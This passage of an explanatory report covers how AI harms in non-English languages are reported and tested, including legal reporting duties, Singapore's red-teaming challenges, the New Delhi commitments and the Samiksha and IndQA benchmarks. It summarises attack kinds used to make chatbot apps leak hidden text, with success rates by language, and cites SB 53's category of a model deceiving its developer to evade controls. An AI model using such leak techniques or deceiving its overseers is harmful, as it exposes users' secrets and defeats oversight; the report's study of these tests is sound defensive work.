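| Users | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 500 | 50 |
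| Reports per million users | 50 | 50 |

Suppose users in Country B are ten times as likely to be harmed as users in Country A, but send a tenth as many reports in total. A developer that ranks countries by number of reports will deal with Country A first. Dividing each country's reports by its number of users doesn't fix this, because it makes the two countries look equally safe. People in Country B may report harms less often because the form is in a foreign language or because nobody answered them last time.

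To correct the figures, the developer needs an estimate of the harm rate that doesn't depend on complaints. It could pay native speakers to grade a random sample of conversations, drawn with users' consent. If they found harm to 10 of 1,000 sampled users in Country B, the estimated harm rate would be 1%. That would mean about 10,000 people had been harmed, so each of the 50 reports would represent about 200 of them, whereas each report in Country A represents 20.

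Such an estimate would be rough, because with only 10 cases in the sample, the true harm rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. The developer also needs to know how many users it has in each country, and with a messaging service only the deployer may know that. Reporting rates also differ between types of harm, since patients notice absurd errors more easily than omissions. Dai and colleagues point to research on residents' reports of city problems, which suggests that statistical methods can correct for some of these differences. However, these methods can't detect a kind of harm that nobody reports.

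Even if the developer pays for a random sample, the reports are still useful for finding problems that the graders were not looking for and for noticing a sudden change between samples.

### Public records of AI harm

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms involving any company's AI. The FLARE-AI survey says it gathers incidents already reported in the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that scans the world's news for AI incidents. It also wrote a common reporting framework, which some governments, such as the Netherlands, use to share information internally. At the time of the survey, the public could not submit reports through the framework.

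Relying on news coverage is likely to skew these records towards countries with large technology presses and towards harms that make a good story. A patient in Tigray who stops taking antibiotics after reading a bad translation will probably never appear in a newspaper. If a journalist did write about the patient, the story might not mention the model involved. A low count for a country could mean that AI does little harm there, or that few journalists cover it. Even the recorded cases may be of limited use to an engineer. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The entry is about how the police used the software and gives little detail of how the software behaved.

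In July 2026, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two staff members of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales called for a permanent international mechanism to document AI harms in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026). They argue that affected communities usually notice a harm before it appears in global datasets or scientific reviews. They want the mechanism to work alongside the UN's scientific panel, so that evidence can influence governments before researchers reach a consensus.

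Under the proposal, this wouldn't necessarily require a new institution. Local groups, journalists and trade unions already document harms, but they need independent funding, shared standards for their evidence and a formal way to submit it. Existing UN human rights bodies could then examine it. Independent funding would reduce the risk of capture by companies, and reports would no longer have to go through a newspaper first. But the proposal is aimed mainly at governments and covers much more than model behaviour, including mining, labour and data centres' water use, so a charity that wants one Tigrinya word corrected would still need to reach the developer.

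### What companies must report by law

Two major AI laws require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices.

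Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The first would cover a patient who died after a mistranslation led them to stop treatment. Whether the patient's location matters depends on the article. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*), so there would be no such authority for a death in Ethiopia. Article 55 sets no geographical limit on incidents, so a provider could have to report a death abroad. But it also requires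 providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and a company could argue that its reporting duty has the same limit. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 that expressly excluded the Article 55 duty.

California's law covers a much narrower set of harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

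- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Under these definitions, the harm can happen outside California. They would cover a model that escaped control and killed someone in Nairobi, but not a mistranslation that killed 60 patients, wherever it happened.

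| Law | Who must report | Would a fatal mistranslation in Ethiopia count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Possibly; the text leaves the location open |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Probably not; the duty refers to the member state where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No; the location doesn't matter, but the kind of harm does |

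SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the text doesn't say they must live in California. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. California's public records law doesn't cover either kind of report. The state can share them with the federal government and other parts of the state government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual summary, but a clinic abroad could not rely on that for a timely warning.

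SB 53 also requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish the languages the model supports and a way for people to contact the company. This may be more useful to the charity. A developer that listed Tigrinya could hardly say later that it never meant to serve Tigrinya speakers. However, the law gives people no right to a reply.

### Floods, exposure and the freedom to ignore reports

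A reporting system that is easy to use may attract more reports than anyone can read. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the 2025 proposal with 33 others, raised this problem in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) and said that the organisations behind such schemes need to be credible. Security researchers also warned the FLARE-AI team about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Such software may work worst in the languages that models handle badly, so a person might still have to sort reports in Tigrinya, for example. High volume is less of a problem when reports are pooled, since twenty vague complaints about the same thing are more informative than one. But people can also organise false complaints, as they do when they flood a business with bad reviews.

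Reporters may also expose themselves or others to harm. A safe harbour binds the developer but not the reporter's government or employer. A discharge note can identify a patient even without a name, and a report by "a physician who reads Tigrinya" may identify its author in a small town. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and doesn't store reports centrally, which also avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. However, if a report is anonymous, the developer can't ask follow-up questions or warn the reporter's clinic when a fix fails.

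A more basic weakness is that developers can ignore the reports they receive. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. It found that people who did not speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study, so outsiders who had shown that the problem was general could not tell whether anything had changed.

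Requiring AI developers to reply to reports would help, and consumer finance offers a precedent. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks and requires them to respond, according to Dai and colleagues. They criticise this system for treating complaints one at a time, but it might still help a charity whose report has gone unanswered. A government could impose the same duty on AI developers, with a deadline. California would be well placed to do so, since many of the largest developers have their headquarters there and SB 53 already requires them to provide a point of contact. But its legislators answer to Californian voters and may have less reason to act for patients in Ethiopia, who can't vote there.

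## Singapore's red-teaming challenges

A government can also look for a model's failures without waiting for complaints. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get AI models to produce biased answers. IMDA both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy, so it has reasons to expose weaknesses in models and to stay on good terms with the companies that make them.

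IMDA's partner was Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. In 2023 it had helped run a public contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people there tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI and Google. In Singapore, Humane Intelligence acted as an intermediary between the testers and the developers by supplying the testing platform, training the testers and analysing the results with IMDA.

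### How the 2024 challenge worked

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) divides the work into four stages: defining the risks, designing the challenge, judging the answers and analysing the results.

To define the risks, IMDA started from an American benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. In two online workshops in October 2024, it asked experts from each country how such biases appeared there. The experts then voted for the biases that concerned them most.

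| Country | Partner institute | Language tested besides English | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Chinese | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional | Indonesian | Social class, geography, religion |
| Japan | University of Tokyo | Japanese | Gender, social class, ethnicity |
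| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social class |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social class |
| South Korea | NAVER | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai | National identity, social class, geography |
| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age |

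The American list had no category for caste, which the Indian experts put first. It did include age, but the Vietnamese experts worried about prejudice against the young, because people in Vietnam tend to consider their elders wiser.

The organisers merged these concerns into four categories and added an open category for problems such as caste. They told the testers to write like ordinary users. For example, a tester could ask for advice about a colleague who might become pregnant, but shouldn't just ask for a sexist story. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt to produce, two if it took two, one if it took three, and none if it took more. The organisers favoured short exchanges because they wanted to turn the data into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone could put to later models.

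The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23-8B, and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. Each country tested three of them under code names. All four date from 2024 or earlier and have newer successors, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

The 54 experts who came to Singapore worked in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Each country sent five testers and one annotator. On 5 November the testers spent two hours on prompts in English and two on prompts in their regional language. They flagged answers they considered biased and gave their reasons. Their country's annotator then decided whether each flagged answer in the regional language was harmful, while IMDA staff judged the English ones. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online over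 12 days.

| | Flagged answers | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| In person, total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA and Humane Intelligence used software to group the English answers by theme, and Humane Intelligence's analysts reviewed the data in every language. Some of the biases would be easy for a reviewer in California to miss. When one tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, the model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, matching ethnic stereotypes that a Singaporean would recognise.

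### Why 69.4% is not a failure rate

Of the 1,335 cases accepted in person, 927 (69.4%) were in regional languages. Campaign Asia reported this figure under the headline *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*, which could easily be misread to mean that the models gave biased answers 70% of the time in Asian languages. We can't calculate that failure rate because IMDA does not publish how many prompts the testers tried, including those that got harmless answers.

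Regional languages could make up 69.4% of the accepted cases whether or not the models failed more often in those languages, depending on how many prompts the testers tried in each. If they tried 2,000 prompts in English and 2,000 in regional languages, the models would have failed on about 20% of the English prompts and 46% of the others. But if they tried 1,500 in English and 3,400 in regional languages, the failure rate would be 27% for both.

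The second set of numbers is less likely, since each session lasted two hours. But the testers had practised in English first and could reuse their prompts in the regional-language session. IMDA also acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result.

The acceptance rates, 67% for regional languages and 49% for English, don't settle the question either, because different people judged the two sets. IMDA's staff judged the English answers. The regional-language annotators came from the same delegations as the testers, whose points counted towards team prizes, so they may have been more generous. The rates also don't measure how often the models failed, because they are shares of flagged answers only. *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (Chia, 2025) treats the 5,313 flagged answers as everything the models generated, so it appears that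 more than half of all their answers were biased. IMDA makes a similar mistake when it says that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion and ethnicity in English succeeded, since that figure is also a share of flagged answers.

The report lists further limitations. Testers put different prompts to each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and the model may have picked whichever came first. Swapping their order would test this. Annotators also had to decide whether a generalisation was harmful or just true. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as bias, though many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

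Participants' impressions didn't always match the published pattern. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), written by two members of the Japanese delegation, says that the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other teams found it easier in their own languages.

The scoring partly explains another widely reported figure, that 86.1% of accepted in-person cases took a single prompt. Testers earned three times as much for succeeding with one prompt as with three, so they had little reason to hold longer conversations. Still, the figure shows that one ordinary-looking prompt was often enough. The models' safeguards may well have been weaker outside English too, but we can't tell from the challenge by how much.

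### What reached the developers

IMDA mentions "agreements from model companies" but does not publish their terms. According to Chia, the developers had responded to an open call. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini was among the models, although Google gave a talk to the testers and appears in the report's acknowledgements. Claude was the only one of the four models that outsiders couldn't download and run, so the organisers depended most on Anthropic's cooperation. In an earlier project with Anthropic, IMDA planned to use the company's models and research tools to develop red-teaming methods for Singapore's languages, according to Marketing-Interactive.

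The public report gave developers a method, nine national lists of biases and translated examples of bad answers. It also advised them to state clearly which languages their models support, and to hire organisations with the linguistic and cultural knowledge to audit those models. But the report doesn't break down the results by model, so Anthropic could not learn from the published figures how often Claude had failed. IMDA had a good reason to avoid a ranking, since the prompts differed. The testers' guide also listed a much smaller Llama model and a different version of Aya from the ones the testers used, and the correct versions are given only in a footnote.

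The companies may have received more in private. IMDA describes the evaluations as providing "actionable, targeted feedback", but it does not say whether each developer received the conversations with its own model. An engineer would need those conversations to reproduce the failures.

A spokesman for AI Singapore told Chia that its developers were studying the findings to improve SEA-LION. Unusually, AI Singapore was also one of the nine partner institutes. No known public document from Anthropic, Meta or Cohere links a model change to the challenge. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because companies rarely explain individual post-training changes. If later models handle the same prompts better, the reasons might also be unrelated to the challenge.

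The testers themselves would struggle to find out whether a company had acted on their feedback. Their guide said that feedback "can help companies improve their models", but the code names hid which model had given each answer. A Thai tester who flagged an insulting answer would not know which company's next release to check.

The findings did reach the industry in a looser sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main frontier developers, cites the challenge as research on cultural blind spots in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). However, the document uses this study of stereotypes to support better testing for dangers that developers already track, namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The citation does not show that anyone reduced the stereotypes.

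A benchmark might have more effect than a report. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for IMDA or Humane Intelligence, say in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that Singapore's government was "actively pursuing" work that followed from the challenge, including benchmarks. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a separate benchmark with Singaporean state funding, found that models still struggled with culturally nuanced safety risks in Southeast Asia. It covers safety more broadly, so it can't show whether the stereotypes found in 2024 have become less common.

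### The 2026 challenge

IMDA held a second challenge from 19 to 21 January 2026, on data leakage, in which an app reveals information it should keep secret. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined the original nine countries, adding Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino to the languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) names Terra Systems, an IT and security company, as its partner and does not mention Humane Intelligence.

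Google and AI Singapore were the supporting developers. The organisers built seven simulated apps, including a vending machine and a coding assistant, on either Google's Gemma 3 or a Gemma-based version of SEA-LION. Testers scored by getting each app to output a hidden piece of text. They had three hours, half for the apps in English and half for the same apps in their regional language. IMDA machine-translated the apps, and the partner institutes checked the translations.

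The report sorts the attacks into four kinds and gives the share of attempts that worked.

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the aim of a request in wording or dialect that the app may misread | 48% | 59% |
| Changing spelling, characters or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Using local manners, authority or social situations | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical or other task | 46% | 47% |

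Unlike the 2024 results, these figures include failed attempts, so they give a success rate. They don't predict how often a real app would leak data, since the testers were attacking on purpose and at least one app had no meaningful safeguards. They only partly support IMDA's conclusion that regional-language apps were generally weaker. The gap between regional languages and English was very large for altered spelling and almost nil for disguised tasks, and social and cultural attacks worked better in English. An average across countries can also hide a language that did much worse than the rest.

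In the most striking example, a tester spent 1.09 hours and tried 58 techniques before an app leaked its secret in English, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, one simple question worked instantly. According to the later report, the tester used the same question in both languages, but the earlier summary describes a more elaborate argument in English. Luck may also have played a part, since in another test the same Khmer question failed on one attempt and succeeded on another when only the hidden text had changed.

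Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes but had less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean testers found that prompts in colloquial Malay extracted secrets more easily than prompts in formal Malay translated from English. Developers therefore can't assume that repairing safeguards in one language repairs them in another.

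IMDA advises the people who build and run apps to put each test prompt to the app repeatedly, check answers before users see them, and tune and test every supported language separately. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a case from a separate IMDA testing scheme. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, submitted a chatbot meant to explain staff benefits. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named specific securities in a way that a user could take as investment advice. The bank found this by testing its own product, and it could restrict what the chatbot discussed without sending a report to a frontier developer.

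### Who chose the subject

In 2024 IMDA chose bias as the subject, but each country's experts decided which biases mattered. In 2026 every country tested the same seven apps for the same kind of failure. Local experts checked translations and looked for ways to break the apps, but the report doesn't describe any workshops where people from Cambodia or Laos could rank the harms that worried them.

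Erica Liaw, an AI governance manager at IMDA, told GovInsider that the new challenge moved from models to applications because that is where citizens have most contact with AI. The change may also have made results easier to judge. Annotation was the hardest part of the 2024 project, because IMDA struggled to find people who knew each language and culture well enough, and annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. There is little room for such disagreement when a tester's task is to extract a hidden string of text.

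Data leakage was also already on the government's agenda. On the day the challenge began, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) presented a joint exercise on the subject with South Korea's institute, one of several in which government institutes have tested models together. Nothing published suggests that developers chose the topic, but it suits them because data leaks resemble the security flaws they already pay bounties for, and when an app leaks a secret, the company that built the app shares the blame.

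Kennedy and colleagues argue that when a public body helps to run such exercises, civil society keeps its "agenda-setting power" over AI, a phrase they take from UNESCO. The 2026 challenge fits this argument poorly, because a state agency set the subject and the local partners were mostly universities and government bodies. These partners also picked the testers, which matters if the choice of testers affects what is found. Computer scientists and security specialists nominated by an institute will probably find more problems with passwords than with discharge notes. Even if Tigrinya had been included, neither challenge would have been likely to uncover the insecticide error.

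Data leakage is still a reasonable subject for the region, though a country's experts might have ranked another one first. A Cambodian patient whose medical record leaks through a chatbot is harmed just as a patient in Boston would be, and the leak may happen more easily in Khmer.

### Local knowledge and voluntary access

Asking local people to define harm seems to find problems that translated tests miss. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compared English test prompts translated directly into Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer with versions adapted to local culture. All four small models tested failed more often on the adapted prompts in every language, by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

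A state agency can also bring together people whom a small charity probably could not. IMDA got institutes from China, India, Japan and Myanmar to work together, and Anthropic and Meta cooperated in 2024. But IMDA had no power to make a company take part, and neither challenge tested ChatGPT, one of the most widely used chatbots. If companies that expect embarrassing results stay away, the published findings will mainly cover companies that are more confident or more cooperative.

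Humane Intelligence also depends on that cooperation, though there is no evidence that this softened the 2024 findings, which are quite critical. But because the report doesn't break down results by model, no single company had to answer for them. People who ran the challenge also wrote most of the detailed accounts of it. One of these, *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), describes the challenge as the first of its kind. An outside review could ask the developers what they received and whether they used it.

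The challenges were also short. In 2024 the in-person testers had four hours on a platform that many delegations found buggy, and annotators struggled to finish in time. According to the University of Tokyo account, testers wanted future events to include students and volunteers with more time to write prompts and study the answers. In 2026 the testers had only three hours, and the winners received token prizes. Experts may give up a few days for an event like this, but a permanent channel would need people whose job is to keep testing and follow up with developers.

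IMDA recommended repeated red teaming to track whether safeguards improve in each language. But it changed the subject, the models and the scoring between its two challenges, so comparing their results can't show whether safeguards improved. In February 2025 IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar challenge on cultural bias in more of the country's regions and in languages beyond Hindi, but it gave no date. India had only five testers in the 2024 challenge, too few to represent the country, so a larger exercise would be useful in itself. If IndiaAI also put the 2024 Hindi prompts to current models, it could show whether the answers had improved.

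## The New Delhi commitments and tests built with local experts

If the organisers of a red-teaming event keep the prompts and write down what a good answer would contain, they have a test set that a developer can run on every new model without bringing anyone back to Singapore. A complaint is usually read once and not revisited after it is closed, whereas a test question can be rerun to check whether a fix still works after the next update.

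Test scores influence training too. They help developers choose which of several candidate versions of a model to release. A low score in one language can justify paying for more data in that language. In post-training, a developer can use the scoring rule as a reward, which makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Developers can use a complaint in these ways only after somebody turns it into a scored test question.

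### From a health worker's remark to a training target

Suppose a health worker in Karnataka, India, visits a man who has stopped taking his tuberculosis tablets. He had asked a chatbot in Kannada whether he could stop now that he felt well, and he took its vague reply as a yes. He tells her that the tablets upset his stomach and that the neighbours keep asking why he goes to the clinic.

Someone turns this case into a test question: "I have taken TB tablets for two months and feel well. Can I stop?" Anyone can reuse the question without identifying the patient. But it leaves out the upset stomach and the neighbours, so a model can pass without addressing the reasons he stopped.

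The question then needs a scoring rule, or rubric. A doctor might give five points for telling the patient to finish the course, three for explaining that the disease can return in a drug-resistant form, and two for saying whom to see about side effects. The health worker might give points for using words that a man with little schooling could follow. If nobody asks her, an answer in textbook Kannada that covers the doctor's three points gets ten out of ten, even if the patient couldn't understand it.

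A person, or more often another AI model, applies the rubric, and the developer averages the results. On a test of 1,000 questions where a model scores about 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. If five of the questions are about tuberculosis in Kannada, a model that goes from failing all five to passing all five gains half a point, which is well within that margin, so nobody will notice unless the developer looks at Kannada health questions separately.

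Finally, the developer tries to raise the score. Training on the question itself may teach the model that one answer and little else. The developer would do better to pay Kannada-speaking health workers to write several hundred related conversations, and to keep the original question out of training as a check. It would then have traced one bad answer to a class of failures, which often doesn't happen with a complaint. But the process doesn't require anyone to tell the health worker, and the man still needs someone to get him back on his tablets.

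### The two New Delhi pledges

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, a group of AI companies promised to do more testing of this kind. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026).

In the first pledge, the companies commit to publishing statistics on how people use AI at work and in the economy. They will draw these from anonymised, aggregated usage data and publish them "by the next AI Summit", either themselves or through an international project. In the second, they commit to testing their systems' abilities in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and working with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. The companies decide which tools and benchmarks to use and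 which AI systems to test.

*The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 signatories to the New Delhi commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, since *India AI Summit*, a commentary by the Indian think tank CPPR, counts 13. The 11 do not include xAI, whose chatbot Grok had faced action from several governments that winter.

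The deadline for the usage pledge is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, but the evaluation pledge has no deadline. As ThePrint reports it, the evaluation pledge doesn't specify which languages a company must cover or require it to publish the results. A company could fulfil the pledge by testing its model in Hindi and Spanish without releasing the scores, even if the model remained bad at Tigrinya. There is no route for complaints and no penalty for doing nothing. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which is also voluntary.

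Usage statistics for each country or language would make pooled user reports easier to interpret. But the pledge concerns jobs and economic adoption, and a company could satisfy it with worldwide totals that don't separate Kannada speakers from other users.

Commentators disagree about whether the pledges were progress. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by IAPS, a think tank that works mainly on frontier risks, calls them a retreat from the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. Companies agreed there to set thresholds for intolerable risks and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluation pledge "a massive step forward". This disagreement largely repeats Orembo's dispute about model risks and deployment risks. The Seoul promises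 also show that companies may not keep voluntary pledges, since IAPS notes that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they promised.

### What the signatories have done

Usage statistics are not due until the Geneva summit, so a signatory that has not yet published any has not broken its commitment. The evaluation work that is easiest to find began before the commitments or alongside them. OpenAI released a test of Indian languages and culture in November 2025. Microsoft had already helped to build Samiksha, a health test described below. The Asia Group lists Anthropic's plans for local evaluations with the Indian partners Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI among the announcements made at the New Delhi summit.

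The pledges therefore seem to describe what some companies were already doing, so it is hard to credit them with causing that work. They may still help staff at those companies who want a budget for more languages, and outside groups can ask about them at the next summit, in Geneva. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) announced regular calls, starting that spring, to align its partners' work with that summit.

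### Samiksha

Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya built Samiksha, a test named after a Sanskrit-derived word for careful analysis. The Collective Intelligence Project works on giving the public more say over AI, and Karya pays people in low-income Indian communities for data work. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2025.

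Bhatia and colleagues credit India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, with helping to shape Samiksha. In the pilot paper, the participants are representatives of five health organisations and a group of paid data workers. Four of the organisations already ran chatbots. Their representatives described what patients ask and what a good or bad answer looks like, and two shared real questions from their chatbots with users' consent. The researchers used the interviews to develop eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and a scoring rubric.

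Fifteen data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions based on their own lives. They also adapted English questions from the chatbot logs into their languages, adding local context where needed. Karya paid them 10 rupees a question. The workers were aged 19 to 36, 14 of the 15 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Although they were closer to the patients than staff at a laboratory in California would be, they had little in common with, for example, an elderly farmer who has never used a chatbot.

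Their questions include details that a translated medical exam would leave out. One person had dengue fever and wanted to know whether papaya leaves would help. Another had diabetes and was tired of taking tablets. A third wrote that the older women at home said to breastfeed a baby straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevented it. The older women's advice is right in general, since the World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth. A model that has learned to side with doctors whenever a family disagrees with them could get this wrong.

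The researchers put the 810 questions to Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, Sarvam-M from India, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and compared the answers in pairs. Qwen3 came first, Sarvam-M was close behind and Llama was last. All three models are now old, and the pilot did not test a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots most Indians use today.

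The raters recorded a voice note explaining each judgement, which gives developers some of the detail a score leaves out, such as that an answer was correct but sounded like a government circular. The method is weakest at checking accuracy. The researchers decided against writing model answers, partly because experts' time is expensive and partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. Raters instead used their general knowledge to judge whether the information seemed trustworthy, so a fluent answer with the wrong dose could score well.

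The researchers also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, grade the same answers. Both gave nearly everything high marks. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together. In the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M, so a health charity that let GPT-4o choose between them would have picked the model people liked less.

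Some of the mismatch may be statistical, since scores bunched near the top leave little room for correlation. People also disagree about what makes an answer helpful. Still, the mismatch is a serious problem for the whole approach, which relies on AI judges to make it cheap to rerun a test on every new model.

### OpenAI's IndQA

OpenAI took a different approach with IndQA, its own test set for India. It recruited 261 experts, including journalists, linguists, scholars and artists, who wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Each question has an ideal answer and a rubric with weighted points, and an AI model grades the responses. The ten categories cover cultural subjects such as food, literature, religion, law and sport. None covers health, so the questions about tuberculosis and breastfeeding would have no obvious place.

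OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own best models had failed. At launch its strongest model, GPT-5, scored about 35%. Because of the filter, that score understates how well the model answers Indian cultural questions in general. The filter makes the test more useful for training, since the remaining questions focus on what the models can't do, but it also makes comparisons with other companies' models unreliable, as OpenAI acknowledges.

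Results from a test that a developer owns can reach the people who train the model more directly, because the people who commission the test work at the same company. OpenAI said it would use IndQA to track improvement, whereas the researchers who built Samiksha first have to persuade a developer to run it. But a developer that owns the test also chooses its subject. OpenAI's experts could decide what makes a good question about Tamil literature, but only after the company had decided that the test would be about culture. Samiksha's researchers likewise picked health, and the health organisations then chose the topics within it.

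### A joint test by government institutes

Governments have also tried to build a test that covers several languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, with Kenya among the other participants, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*. The participants tested two models that anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

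The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They found that the strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and kind of harm. People who checked the AI judges' work found that its reliability varied too, which fits the Samiksha result. The institutes recommended adapting translations to local culture, giving human graders clearer instructions and checking the prompts given to AI judges more thoroughly.

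Most of these prompts test whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, so the exercise is better evidence about misuse than about failures in ordinary use. A model could pass every question in all ten languages and still translate "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in the discharge note of a patient who had asked for nothing improper.

### Translated tests and unanswered communities

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India, published their criticism two months after the summit. They argue that a translated English test keeps the assumptions of the place where it was written. Tuberculosis is common in India and rare in much of the West, so a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. A model that gives advice on reproductive health in the Philippines needs test questions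 that are not only in good Tagalog but also reflect the social barriers there.

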